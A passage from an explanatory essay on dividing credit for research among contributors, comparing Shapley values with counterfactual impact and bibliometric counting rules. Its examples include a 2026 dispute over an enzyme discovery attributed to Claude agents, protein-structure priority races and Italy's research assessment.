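With fifty such parties on the list, the funder gets 1.94, lab A 0.79 and lab B 0.02. These are in the ratio 100 : 41 : 1, which is close to the 100 : 40 : 0 of their counterfactual impacts. A player adds value only by arriving after all fifty necessary parties, and by then almost everyone else has usually arrived too. What the player adds is therefore nearly always what it adds to the coalition of everybody else. If $m$ is the number of necessary background parties, then for large $m$

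$$\phi_i \approx \frac{v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})}{m}.$$

If we kept adding the people each contributor depended on, Shapley shares would end up equal to counterfactual impact divided by a very large number. They can give a different ranking from counterfactual impact only because someone stopped adding to the list.

Deciding who counts as a contributor requires a judgement about what kind of thing can earn credit. In another of Gooen's puzzles, Emma notices 30 drowning puppies because a man nearby is talking loudly on his phone. He refuses to help, and she saves them all. Shapley values give him credit for 15 puppies because the rescue wouldn't have happened without him. Gooen then replaces the man with a rock that splashes into the pond. The rock draws Emma's attention just as the man did, but few people would give it credit for 15 puppies. Sempere would like a rule that doesn't need to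 distinguish Newton from the apple that fell on him, but accepts that this may be impossible.

Being a person isn't enough to justify a share either. In Sempere's example, Peter Parasite hears of a project that needs $1,000 and 100 hours of work, and phones Anna Altruist, who supplies all the money and work. If Anna would never have heard of the project otherwise, Peter gets half the credit under Shapley values. Pamela Philanthropist also gets half if she makes the same call and then supplies half the money and half the work.

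### Ways to settle the list

One remedy is to fix the unit in advance. If the players are always individual people, an organisation's credit is the sum of its members' credit, so changing the organisation chart doesn't affect it. Sempere takes this idea to an extreme by treating every moment of a person's consciousness as a player. Peter's phone call would then earn far less than Anna's 100 hours. He admits that nobody could calculate the result exactly, but a person's share would be roughly proportional to the necessary time they put in.

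A unit that suits one kind of contribution can be badly wrong for another. Suppose the players in the vaccination example are dollars, and the extra 500,000 vaccinations needed every dollar the state and the charity spent. The charity provided 0.17% of the money, so it gets credit for 832 vaccinations at $120 each, which makes it look seven times as expensive as the state. The reminders look bad because they cost so little. Counting hours would similarly undervalue a researcher who solves a problem quickly.

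A second approach keeps both organisations and individuals, but on two levels. The Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977, averages only over the joining orders in which members of the same group arrive next to each other. This divides the total among the groups, then each group's share among its members. If the ten state agencies form one group, the charity's cost goes back to $0.40, and each agency gets credit for 325,000 vaccinations. If the two labs form a group, the orders that put the funder between them no longer count, and the averages become 50 for the funder, 35 for lab A and 15 for lab B.

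The Owen value prevents a group from gaining by dividing into more members, but someone still has to decide what the groups are. The labs receive 50 in total as a consortium and 40 as separate players, so they have a reason to form one on paper. The Owen value also requires each player to be in exactly one group, but many researchers belong to more than one, such as a university department and a company.

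The list can also be limited to the people whose choices are under review. This is Ord's rule about live decisions applied to credit, and it removes parents, apples and long-dead mathematicians. It also changes the shares of those who remain:

| Players | Funder | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| All three, with the labs as one group (Owen value) | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Both labs, with the grant already made | – | 70 | 30 |
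| Funder and lab A, with lab B available as a substitute | 80 | 20 | – |
| Funder and lab A, as if lab B did not exist | 50 | 50 | – |
| Lab A alone, with the others in place | – | 40 | – |

Lab A did the same work in every row, yet its share ranges from 20 to 70. The fourth and fifth rows show that leaving lab B off the list can mean either treating it as a lab the funder could have used or treating it as if it didn't exist. Anyone who publishes shares for a shortened list should state which they mean. Shares from reviews with different lists can't be added or compared, so lab A's 70 from a review of labs can't be set against a funder's 80 from a review of grants.

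Another way to deal with the regress is to count only the joining orders that could have happened. Suppose a test for some failure in AI models is worth 20 by itself, and a method that could not have existed without the test raises the total to 100. The ordinary Shapley values are 60 for the test and 40 for the method. But the test had to come first, and in that order the test adds 20 and the method adds 80. Parents and teachers also come first and add nothing until someone builds on what they did, so they get zero.

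The drawback is that early work gets credit only for the value it had before anyone used it. A basic result with no immediate use gets nothing, no matter how much later research needed it. This is the mistake Alice made when she waited for Bob to pay and then took all 15 units. For research, it seems better to use the order of events only when estimating coalition values, by giving the method a value of zero without the test, and then to average over all the orders as usual.

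### Where the coalition values come from

Once the contributors are listed, someone has to estimate what each subset of them, called a coalition, would have produced. A list of $n$ contributors has $2^n$ coalitions. The empty coalition is worth zero by definition, and we can observe what the full group produced, but the other $2^n - 2$ values are guesses.

*From Citations to Contributions* (Ebrahimi, Shetiya and Asudeh, 2026) divides the credit for a paper between its own contribution and the works it cites. It describes the Shapley value as the natural rule for this but doesn't compute it, because a paper with 40 references has about two trillion coalitions, and valuing them would require versions of the paper without some of its references, which nobody has written. Instead, it uses language models to score the parts of the paper that exist. The resulting shares still add up to the total,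 but a cited work's share no longer measures what the paper would have lost without it.

Ebrahimi and colleagues' method also depends on the choice of players. When they traced credit through a set of 17 papers, five had no influence on the others because none of the others cited them. They warn that such a paper could still be influential outside the set.

Past cases can sometimes help estimate what a coalition that never existed would have achieved. For example, a funder's ranking of rejected applications suggests who would otherwise have got the money. Côté and Steuwer doubt that this works for the social customs they study. Only China practised footbinding, so nobody could have learned from an earlier campaign how many families had to stop before the rest followed. Even where there are earlier cases, people disagree about which are similar enough to count. Research has the same problem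 because the most important results tend to have few precedents.

Coalition values are easier to find when someone can rerun the process. Kwon, Lee and Pouliot (2024), in *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model*, apply the Shapley value to economic models, treating groups of parameters as the players. One example compares how badly capital is allocated among firms in China and the United States. To value a coalition, they switch its parameters from one country's values to the other's and run the model again. The results depend on how accurate the model is, but in principle researchers can value every coalition this way.

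Coalition values are easier to measure for research by AI agents than for research by people. Sempere notes that calculating a forecaster's Shapley value would mean seeing what they would have predicted without some of their information, and that amnesia is possible for bots but not for people. The team that had agents try to fix bad behaviour in language models also ran them without the literature survey, which gave it a measured value for that coalition, although from a single run. The same can't be done for the people who wrote the literature, because their careers can't be rerun.

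When there are many players, software usually samples joining orders rather than going through them all. It draws orders at random, records what each player adds on arrival, and averages the results. The contributions in each order add up to $v(N)$, so the estimated shares do too. Lab A adds 100, 40 or nothing depending on the order, with a standard deviation of 36, so 100 sampled orders would estimate its share at about 30, with a standard error of 3.6. For 30 players, 100 orders need at most 2,900 coalition values besides $v(N)$, out of more than a billion. Somebody still has to supply those values, and drawing more orders doesn't correct errors in them.

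If some of the values are unknown, it is more honest to report a range. Kwon and colleagues calculate the highest and lowest share each player could have, given the known values and any limits on the others. Suppose that everything in the funder's game is known except what the funder and lab B would have produced, which could be anything from 0 to 100. The ranges are then:

- 50 to 66.7 for the funder
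- 16.7 to 50 for lab A
- 0 to 16.7 for lab B

The upper ends of the ranges add up to 133.3 and the lower ends to 66.7, because they rest on different assumptions about lab B. The funder's share is highest if lab B is a perfect substitute for lab A, while lab A's share is highest if lab B is useless, and these can't both be true. For anyone who needs one set of figures that adds up, Kwon and colleagues propose choosing the possible shares closest to an equal split. Here that gives the funder 58.3, lab A 33.3 and lab B 8.3. These happen to be near the true shares, but the method would give the same answer if lab B could have produced nothing.

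Shares that add up to the total can still be wrong. If the estimate for the funder and lab B is 90 instead of 60, the funder's share rises by 5, lab A's falls by 10 and lab B's rises by 5. The sum is still 100, so checking it would not reveal the error. If only the total is wrong, and the result is really worth 130, each player should get 10 more. If every coalition value is too high by the same proportion, the percentages are still correct. A committee that can't say what a result is worth may therefore still be able to divide the credit for it, if it can say how much worse the alternatives would have been.

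Counterfactual impact also depends on outcomes that nobody has seen, but it needs only one for each contributor, so an error in guessing that outcome has a larger effect. If lab B would have produced 90 instead of 60, lab A's counterfactual impact falls by 30, from 40 to 10, while its Shapley value falls by 10. With three players and a known total, independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 in the other six coalition values produce an error with a standard deviation of 10 in a counterfactual impact and 5.8 in a Shapley value. In practice the errors are rarely independent, because one person usually makes all the guesses from the same assumptions. Someone who overestimates how easily a lab could be replaced will probably do so in every coalition.

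### The enzyme dispute

In September 2026, a dispute over a biological discovery raised most of these problems at once. It began with Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), which credits the company's AI model with the discovery and describes the human direction as only high-level. The system occurs in very large viruses that infect bacteria. It is built around a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The enzyme's gene sits next to an array of repeated DNA that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

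According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for this type of enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look. Anthropic's scientists wrote the instructions and did the laboratory work. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that the enzyme itself was already known, so the claimed discovery consists of the array and a second protein whose function is unknown.

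Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, replied that his group had studied the same systems for four years and had identified the array more than a year earlier. The group hadn't published any of this, but had used Claude for coding and writing and shared drafts and findings with it. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) quotes another scientist who had discussed the systems with Mestre for years. Anthropic answered that it knew of no earlier publication, that Claude did not train on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to them.

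The argument about credit depends largely on one coalition value, the value of what Anthropic would have found without the Copenhagen group. Suppose the finding is worth 100 and the group alone would have published it later, for a value of 60. These figures are invented, and the group's value is based on what it could have published.

| | Anthropic's agents found it independently | The agents depended on the group's drafts |
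|---|---|---|
| Value of Anthropic alone | 100 | 0 |
| Counterfactual impact, Anthropic | 40 | 40 |
| Counterfactual impact, Copenhagen group | 0 | 100 |
| Shapley value, Anthropic | 70 | 20 |
| Shapley value, Copenhagen group | 30 | 80 |

Anthropic's counterfactual impact is the same either way, because it compares what happened with what the group would have published without Anthropic. Someone therefore needs to settle the dispute to divide the credit, but not to judge whether Anthropic's project was useful.

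The public evidence doesn't show that the agents depended on the group's work. In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, Mestre said he had no proof and thought it more likely that Anthropic's scientists already knew of the systems and steered the agents towards them. He found it striking that both teams had analysed the same 2022 experiment on infected bacteria, though he granted that people in the field do similar things. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, reports that in session transcripts Claude noticed the repeats by reading the DNA directly. That is evidence against heavy steering during the search, but it can't establish what the model had learned beforehand. Anthropic did not publish its exact prompts, and an outside check of those and of the training data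 would be more useful than further argument about the resemblance.

Mestre's preferred explanation, if right, mainly changes the division between Claude and Anthropic's scientists. The preprint's title credits the agents, while Yoon and colleagues are six human authors. Counting Claude as a separate player would split Anthropic's contribution in two. Suppose the finding needed the scientists, Claude and the people who built the DNA databases. If Claude is the scientists' tool, the database builders get half. If Claude is a player, they get a third, and Anthropic, which owns Claude, gets the other two thirds. Counting the 950 agents separately, as if each were necessary, would leave the database builders with 1/952. It seems better to count a model's developer once, however many copies of the model are running.

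The same rule would make Anthropic a contributor to some of its customers' research, including Mestre's. Anthropic would get no credit for his first finding, because he came across the enzymes in 2022 and Claude was released in 2023. For his later work, its share would depend on how well he could have done it with another company's model or with none.

The owners of unpublished data belong on the list if their data could have reached the people who made the discovery, or if they would have published it themselves. If the Copenhagen group was going to publish, it meets the second condition and gets 30 in the table even if Anthropic never used its drafts. The group's share should depend on how soon it would have published, which is hard to judge after four years without a paper. The researchers who ran the 2022 experiment have a simpler claim to credit, because both teams relied on their data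 to show that infected bacteria produce the RNA.

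## How coauthors' shares are calculated in the study of science

Nobody can observe what two of a paper's four authors would have written without the other two. Bibliometrics, the field that measures research by counting publications and citations, mostly avoids this problem by using fixed rules that need only the list of authors. *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970* (Gauffriau, 2020) identifies 32 counting methods that researchers proposed between 1981 and 2018. Only three of them were used in four or more research evaluations.

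### Rules based on the list of authors

Five rules give the authors of one four-author paper these credits:

| Rule | First author | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Fractional counting | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Harmonic counting | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 1 |
| First author only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Double weight for a senior fourth author | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1 |

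Full counting gives each author one credit for a paper, as if they had written it alone. If a four-author paper needed every author, each one's counterfactual impact is also one paper, so the individual figures are defensible. But adding them up counts one paper as four. Fractional counting avoids this by splitting one credit equally among the authors.

*The value and credits of n-authors publications* (2018) argues that the expected value of a paper by $n$ authors should be between one and $n$ times that of a solo paper. If the value per author rose with team size, authors would have a reason to add "ghost" coauthors who did no work. Full counting, which the paper calls excessively generous, uses the upper limit. Fractional counting uses the lower limit and leaves out whatever the authors gained by working together. If a four-author paper is as valuable as two solo papers, an equal split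 of its real value gives each author 0.5.

Harmonic counting uses the order of the names. The author in position $i$ gets credit in proportion to $1/i$, so the share is

$$\frac{1/i}{1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n}}.$$

Harmonic counting gives the author in position i a weight of 1/i and divides it by the sum of all the weights. With four authors the sum is 25/12, so the first author gets 12/25, or 0.48. Hagen (2014), in *Publication metrics*, bases the rule on three principles: the coauthors share one credit, earlier authors get more than later ones, and each author gets less as the team grows. These principles are reasonable, but other rules also satisfy them. If each author got half as much as the one before, for example, the four shares would be 0.53, 0.27, 0.13 and 0.07.

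Any rule of this kind also depends on what the order of names means. In biology the last author is often the head of the lab, yet harmonic counting gives that person the smallest share. Experimental particle physicists list authors alphabetically, so there harmonic counting rewards people whose surnames come early in the alphabet. One remedy is to give a senior author double weight, as in the last row of the table. Another gives the first and corresponding authors a full credit each and the other authors one credit to share; *Collective credit allocation in science* (Shen and Barabási, 2014) attributes this rule to Zhang. This rule brings back double counting, because a four-author paper earns three credits.

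In a sample of 99 bibliometric studies that Gauffriau cites, the choice of counting method could have changed the results of two thirds.

### When the Shapley value gives equal shares

Fractional counting looks like a crude convention, but it is also the Shapley value of a simple game. The players are all the researchers in a field, and a coalition is worth the papers whose authors all belong to it. If paper $k$ has the set of authors $T_k$ and is worth $w_k$, then

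$$v(S) = \sum_{k:\, T_k \subseteq S} w_k.$$

Each paper is one of the simple games in which a group produces a fixed value only if all its members take part, so its authors split $w_k$ equally. Additivity then allows us to add up these shares, and researcher $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{k:\, i \in T_k} \frac{w_k}{|T_k|},$$

which is fractional counting if every paper is worth 1. Karpov (2014), in *Equal weights coauthorship sharing and the Shapley value are equivalent*, justified equal shares in the same way, by proving that they match the Shapley value in specific games.

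The opposite assumption leads to the same formula. *Attacking Power Indices by Manipulating Player Reliability* (2019) uses a game in which a coalition gets credit for a paper if it contains at least one of the paper's authors. Coauthors again get equal shares, but each has a counterfactual impact of zero instead of the paper's full value, because any other coauthor is enough to earn the credit, as with Newton and Leibniz.

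Fractional counting, which gives each author an equal share, matches the Shapley value when we know only the names on the paper. Equal shares are no longer right once we know that the authors had different roles. Suppose a paper has four authors. The first had the idea, the last had the only suitable equipment, and either of the middle two could have done the analysis. The Shapley value gives 5/12 each to the first and last authors and 1/12 each to the middle two. The counterfactual impact is 1 for each of the first and last authors and 0 for each of the middle two.

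Unequal reliability, the subject of the 2019 paper, has a similar effect. Suppose either of two authors could write a paper worth 1 by working alone, but one is certain to finish it and the other has an even chance. The coalition values are 1 for the reliable author, 0.5 for the unreliable one and 1 for the two together. The shares are then 0.75 and 0.25.

### Shares from citations

Some methods use citation records as evidence of authors' roles. According to Gauffriau's review, Papapetrou and colleagues proposed in 2011 to calculate authors' Shapley values from citation counts. Citations can stand in for coalition values if some of the authors have also published without the others. Suppose Ana's solo papers average 10 citations, Ben's average 20, and their joint papers average 50. Each gets their solo average plus half of the remaining 20 citations, so Ana's share of a joint paper is 20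 and Ben's is 30.

The weakness is that Ana's solo papers may have been smaller projects on other subjects, in which case 10 is a poor guess at how the joint paper would have done if she had written it alone. Larger teams have a worse problem, because four authors can form 14 smaller groups and hardly any team has published in all of them.

Shen and Barabási don't estimate coalition values at all. They look at what else people cite when they cite the paper, on the theory that this shows whose work they take it to be. Their calculation has four steps:

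1. Collect every paper that cites the one in question.
2. List everything that those papers cite, including the original paper, and count how many of them cite each item. Call this count $s_j$ for item $j$.
3. Split one credit for each item equally among its authors, and let $A_{ij}$ be the part that goes to coauthor $i$ of the original paper.
4. Give each coauthor the total $c_i = \sum_j A_{ij} s_j$, then rescale the totals so that they add up to 1.

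Suppose 40 papers cite our four-author paper. The paper itself gives each author 40 × 1/4 = 10. Twenty of the 40 also cite a paper that the fourth author wrote alone, which gives that author 20 more. Ten also cite a paper that the first author wrote with one outsider, which gives the first author 5 more. The totals, in author order, are 15, 10, 10 and 30, so the shares are 0.23, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.46. If the 40 papers cited no other work by any of the four, each share would be 0.25.

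Shen and Barabási tested the method on 63 multi-author papers that led to a Nobel Prize in physics, chemistry or medicine. In 51 papers (81%), the laureates had the largest shares. The method doesn't use the order of names, and it identified laureates at different positions in the list. Albert Fert, who won in 2007, was the third of nine authors on his paper and got 24% of the credit, while none of the others got more than 12%.

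The method's failures show more clearly what the shares measure. Steven Chu won the 1997 Nobel Prize in Physics for a 1985 paper on slowing atoms with lasers, but the method gives him 24% and his coauthor Arthur Ashkin 40%. Ashkin had pioneered the use of light to trap particles, and people who cited the 1985 paper often cited his earlier work too. Chu gets the larger share if the calculation includes only works published after 1985. For the two papers behind the 2011 physics prize, the method gives the largest share to Alex Filippenko, who coauthored both papers but didn't lead either.

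The method's success on 51 papers is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Nobel committees choose people whom their field already regards as leaders, and citations reflect the same opinion. For the paper that announced the discovery of pulsars, the method gives Antony Hewish the largest share, 25%, against 19% for Jocelyn Bell. That agrees with the committee, which gave him a prize in 1974 and left her out, but it can't settle whether the committee was fair to her, which people still argue about.

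Most laureates' shares also rose in the three years after their prize. The prize made them more famous but did not change who had done the work, so neither counterfactual impact nor the Shapley value would give them a larger share for winning it. Shen and Barabási write that their method captures perceived rather than actual contribution and should not be the only way to allocate credit. They also warn that it puts young scientists at a disadvantage, because citations take years to build up.

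### Dividing an Italian university's score

In Italy's national research assessment, the VQR, software can compute the value of every coalition of researchers. For the years 2011 to 2014, each university submitted up to two publications per researcher and assigned each publication to only one of its authors. A national agency, ANVUR, scored the publications from 0 to 1, and each university's funding depended on its total score.

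The agency also used the scores to judge people, but inconsistently. It credited recently hired researchers with the publications their university had formally assigned to them, but it credited members of PhD committees with the best submitted publications they had coauthored, even if those were assigned to someone else. The second method is a form of full counting.

Lupia, Mendicelli and colleagues (2017), in *Computing the Shapley Value in Allocation Problems*, propose dividing the university's total by Shapley value instead. A coalition is worth the highest total its members could reach with the submitted publications if each can take two.

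A smaller example, in which only one publication counts per researcher, shows the effect. Ana and Ben have a joint paper with a score of 1, and Ana has a solo paper with a score of 0.4. The university does best by assigning the joint paper to Ben and the solo paper to Ana, for a total of 1.4. Ben's official score is then 1 and Ana's is 0.4, although she worked on both papers and he worked on only one. In the game, each of them alone is worth 1, so each has a Shapley value of 0.7. Each has a counterfactual impact of only 0.4, because if one of them were absent, the university would still submit the joint paper under the other's name.

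Ana's solo paper raised Ben's share from 0.5 to 0.7, because the university could use her paper only if somebody else took the joint one. These shares fairly reflect what each of them is worth to the university under the rules of the assessment, but they don't measure who did more research. In the game, any coauthor can bring in the whole score of a joint paper, whatever they did on it, and a researcher's third-best paper counts only if a colleague can submit it.

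Even so, Shapley shares are a clear improvement on scores that depend on which publications a university submits. In an example by Lupia and colleagues, three researchers earn a total of 45 and get shares of 14.5, 14.5 and 16. The university could have submitted a different set of publications with the same total, and the shares would be the same. If each researcher instead got the average score of their submitted publications, the first would get 7.7 with one set and 8.5 with the other. Shapley shares are also practical to compute. For Sapienza University of Rome, which has thousands of researchers, a computer took hours to get within 5% of the exact shares, with 99% probability.

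### Dividing credit with the works a paper cites

Credit can also go to the works that a paper cites. To divide it, Ebrahimi and colleagues give the whole paper an importance of 1 and ask a language model to score its sections against each other. They split the 1 among the sections according to these scores, then split each section's share among its subsections and paragraphs in the same way. Because the model's answers vary, they average several. They call the result a contribution tree.

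If a paragraph cites other work, the model assigns a share of the paragraph's importance to the passages that discuss that work. Suppose a section has an importance of 0.2, one of its paragraphs has a quarter of that, and a passage discussing two earlier papers has 60% of the paragraph's importance. The passage is worth 0.03, so each earlier paper gets 0.015. The citing paper keeps the credit for everything outside such passages, and its authors would still need a counting rule to divide that credit.

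As a check, human annotators did the same task for 50 papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked the sections much as they did, with a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 would mean the same order. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.80, and the best of the small models that Ebrahimi and colleagues would like to use in practice reached 0.67. But a section's length was already a good guide to its importance.

Agreement was weaker on which cited works mattered most. The annotators chose the four works they thought most foundational to each paper, and Claude's top four included 1.7 of them on average. Four random picks from 40 references would match only 0.4 on average, but the model still missed more than half of the annotators' choices. Those choices weren't a firm standard either, as the annotators often changed them after seeing the models' answers.

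Credit can also pass from paper to paper. Each paper starts with one unit of credit. The share for its own content stays with it, and the rest is divided among the works it cites, where the same process repeats. In the set of 17 papers that Ebrahimi and colleagues traced, a 2014 paper on machine translation received 47.5% of the influence with only three citations from the others. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, received 12.2% with six.

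The tree can badly undervalue something that a paper depended on. A paper may describe a dataset in one sentence even though the paper would not exist without it. The dataset's counterfactual impact is then the whole paper, but a method based on the text could easily give it 0.01 of the credit.

### Two teams with the same result

Teams that independently make the same discovery publish separate papers, so no counting rule divides credit between them. Shen and Barabási extended their method to such cases and applied it to the six physicists who proposed the theory of the Higgs boson in three papers in 1964. It ranked Peter Higgs first, Tom Kibble second and François Englert third. The Nobel committee chose Higgs and Englert.

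*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measured how biologists divide credit, using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Researchers upload a structure at about the time they submit their paper, and the archive keeps it secret until publication. Hill and Stein looked for races, in which two or more teams had uploaded the same or a very similar protein before any of them could see the others' work, and found 1,611 between 1999 and 2017. They counted the team whose structure became public first as the winner.

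This design suits the question well because the losing team had already finished, so it would almost certainly have been first if the winner had not existed. In one race, a team at the University of California, Irvine published its structure in June 2013, and a team at Leiden University published a nearly identical one in August. The Irvine paper appeared in *Science* and collected 52 citations in five years, while the Leiden paper appeared in a less prominent journal and collected 39.

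Across all races, the scooped papers got 21% fewer citations than the winners, or 44% of the pair's combined total. Most of the difference came from where the papers appeared, since it shrank to 4% between papers in the same journal. Winning wasn't completely random, since 28% of winners came from top-50 universities against 22% of losers, but the quality of the two groups' structures was about the same.

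To compare this split with the two measures, suppose a structure is worth 100 if it becomes public in June and 98 if it becomes public in August. The winner alone is then worth 100, the loser alone 98, and the two together 100.

| | Winner | Loser |
|---|---|---|
| All credit to the first team | 100 | 0 |
| Counterfactual impact | 2 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 51 | 49 |
| Citations, as a share of the pair's total | 56 | 44 |
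| Citation split that biologists expected | 71 | 29 |

The actual split is much closer to the Shapley value than to the first team taking everything, which Hill and Stein describe as the conventional wisdom in science. The losing team also gets a larger share than biologists expect. The 822 biologists Hill and Stein surveyed predicted that a scooped paper would get 59% fewer citations than the winning paper.

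People who cite a protein structure aren't calculating Shapley values, though, and their citations depend partly on a lab's reputation. A well-known lab that beat an obscure one got 65% of the citations, while an obscure lab that beat a well-known one got only 46%. In a Shapley calculation, reputation would matter only if it changed what a team could have produced. The averages may not apply to other fields. A protein has one correct structure, so two papers about it are close substitutes, whereas two economists who study the same question can easily write quite different papers.

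The 44% is also a share of attention, which is a poor guide to what the world gained. In the race between Irvine and Leiden, the Irvine team gave the world access to the structure two months earlier and an independent check on the Leiden result. Most of the 52 papers that cited Irvine would presumably have cited Leiden if the Irvine paper hadn't existed. Citations also don't count anyone who uses a result without writing a paper about it. A company that designs a drug from a protein structure may never cite the structure, and an AI developer that uses a published safety test to find a dangerous fault may never publish what it found. Meanwhile, a mistaken paper can collect many citations from people who are correcting it. A funder could use the 56 to 44 split to share credit between the two teams, but it would still have to decide what the structure was worth, which the pair's 91 citations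 don't measure.

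## What happens when rewards are paid by each measure

Once credit brings money or status, people change what they do in order to earn it. In his 2020 essay, Sempere warns against using Shapley values without saying what the credit is for, and lists five uses:

- Coordinating: choosing what to do together with a group.
- Awarding: giving status to a good example, so that others see what the group admires.
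- Punishing: making a bad example of somebody.
- Incentivising: setting up payments so that people do more of something.
- Attributing: dividing the spoils of something that many people produced.

Sempere thinks Shapley values are imperfect for social uses such as punishment and reward. In an example from Parfit, two people shoot the same victim at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed. By counterfactual impact neither shooter is to blame, and by Shapley values each is to blame for half a death. Both measures are poor guides to punishment, because each shooter did everything a lone murderer does. Sempere also asks how the shooters should divide a $1 million bounty on the victim. An equal split seems right for the bounty, though nobody would halve a prison sentence that way, so the right division depends on what it is used for.

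Rewards also have to account for luck. Sempere suggests averaging a person's Shapley value over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Using the probabilities the person assigned at the time, people who tried to do harm and failed get blame, and people whose good plans went wrong get credit. Using the judge's own probabilities favours competent people who were unlucky. He adds that paying for anything other than results risks paying for incompetence.

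### Paying for counterfactual impact

If a funder pays each contributor an amount equal to their counterfactual impact, each can earn more only by raising the total value of the research. Each therefore wants to do whatever makes that total largest, given what the others do.

Paying researchers by counterfactual impact can cost the funder more or less than the result is worth. If four researchers are all necessary to a result worth 100, the funder owes each of them 100 and pays 400. If two researchers make the same discovery simultaneously, the funder owes them nothing, so the reward gives researchers who expect this no reason to start.

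Paying people for their counterfactual impact also lets them collude. In a case Sempere describes, one person kills somebody whose life is worth 100 and another resurrects them. Ozzie Gooen pointed out that the killer's counterfactual impact is zero, since the other person would undo the harm, while the rescuer's is 100. The two could repeat this a hundred times and collect 10,000 without changing anything. Their Shapley values are −50 and 50, so the pair would earn nothing in total if they were paid by Shapley value.

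A subtler problem is that contributors gain by being hard to replace. Lab A's counterfactual impact was 40 because the funder could have turned to lab B. If lab A keeps its methods secret and lab B can no longer do the work, lab A's counterfactual impact rises to 100 and its Shapley value rises from 30 to 50. Lab A therefore gains from secrecy under both measures, but three times as much when it is paid by counterfactual impact.

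### Paying Shapley values

A funder who pays Shapley values never pays more than the result is worth. But these payments can reward duplication. For example, lab 2 earned 50 for repeating lab 1's result and would have earned 30 for new work.

Sempere is more hopeful about paying forecasters this way. Under some ordinary scoring rules, a forecaster can gain by misleading the others, for example by giving bad reasons for a good prediction. Paying each forecaster their Shapley value would reward them for sharing information. Calculating Shapley values would require knowing what people would have predicted without some of what they had read, so he proposes approximations. In one, a forecaster's reward depends on how much the next person's prediction improves after seeing theirs. In another, two teams work on the same question, and members earn a mixture of their own score and their team's, less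 the rival team's score. He expects this to be wasteful because both teams do the same work.

### Several routes to the same result

Forecasters decide what to reveal, while researchers also decide how to reach a result, and their share of the credit can depend on the route. For example, Euler used Newton's identities to find the sum of $1/n^2$ in 1735, and a later proof uses the Pythagorean theorem instead. Doron-Arad and Mossel prove that, under a certain definition of fairness, no fair rule for credit can also lead a researcher to choose the most valuable route.

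In their model, one player is the creator, who picks a route $r$ from a list. The value $v(S, x)$ is what the contributions of group $S$ are worth if the creator takes route $x$. The full value $v(N, x)$ can differ between routes, because one proof may be clearer than another. A credit rule looks at the values for every route and at the route taken, and gives each player a share $\phi_i(v, r)$ that is never negative. They consider four properties:

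1. Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the route taken.
2. Nullity: a player who adds nothing on any route gets nothing.
3. Submodularity: considering overlapping contributions together never creates extra credit.
4. Incentive compatibility: if the creator adds something on at least one route, the routes that earn her the most are also the ones with the highest total value.

Submodularity is a weaker version of additivity. For two sets of values $v$ and $w$, let $v \vee w$ take the larger of the two numbers for every group and route, and $v \wedge w$ the smaller. Then

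$$\phi(v \vee w, r) + \phi(v \wedge w, r) \le \phi(v, r) + \phi(w, r).$$

Additivity would require the two sides to be equal.

Suppose a researcher can prove a theorem by her own route, which gives a result worth 0.1, or by a route that rests entirely on a colleague's work, which gives a result worth 1. She adds nothing to the colleague's route, and the colleague adds nothing to hers. The argument then goes like this:

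1. Split the values into two parts. One part keeps the values for the route she takes and puts zeros everywhere else. The other part keeps the values for the route she doesn't take.
2. The second part gives the route taken a value of zero. By efficiency, the shares from it add up to zero, and since no share is negative, everybody's share is zero.
3. Under additivity, her credit is the sum of her credit from the two parts, so it equals her credit from the first part. Submodularity leads to the same place. The larger of the two parts is always the original value and the smaller is always zero, so nobody can get more than they get from the first part. The totals are equal, so nobody can get less either.
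4. The rule therefore ignores the route she didn't take. By nullity, she gets nothing for using the colleague's work. If she takes her own route, the colleague gets nothing, so by efficiency she gets the full 0.1.

She earns more from her own route, and the world gets a tenth of what it could have had. Replacing 0.1 with a smaller positive number can bring the loss as close to total as one likes. So no rule can have all four properties. The theorem also covers rules that share credit in order of time. Doron-Arad and Mossel also show that adding symmetry and full additivity leaves only one rule, the Shapley value of the route taken.

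The example is extreme because the researcher adds nothing to the better route. If that route needed both her work and the colleague's, her Shapley share would be 0.5, and she would take it unless her own route were worth more than that. But this protection weakens as a result builds on more people's work. With nine necessary predecessors her share is 0.1, so she earns more from any route of her own worth more than 0.1. Software engineers face a familiar version of this temptation when they can either use an existing library or rewrite it themselves, and payment by Shapley value rewards them for rewriting it.

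One solution is to give up submodularity. Doron-Arad and Mossel describe a rule that divides the value of the route taken equally among everyone who would add something on at least one route. Here both people qualify, whichever route she takes. She gets 0.05 from her own route and 0.5 from the colleague's, so she chooses the better one. Doron-Arad and Mossel compare the rule to citations, which acknowledge earlier work without measuring each contribution. As a way of paying people it seems odd, because somebody whose work nobody used earns as much as the person who did the most. For example, Pythagoras would get a share of the reward for Euler's proof. The shares also depend on how many unused routes the judges can think of.

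Doron-Arad and Mossel note a second way out. Their theorem takes the value of each group on the chosen route as given, and it doesn't forbid using counterfactuals to define those values. The option-based values from the duplication example do this. The researcher alone could have produced 0.1, and the colleague's work alone could have supported a result worth 1, so her share is

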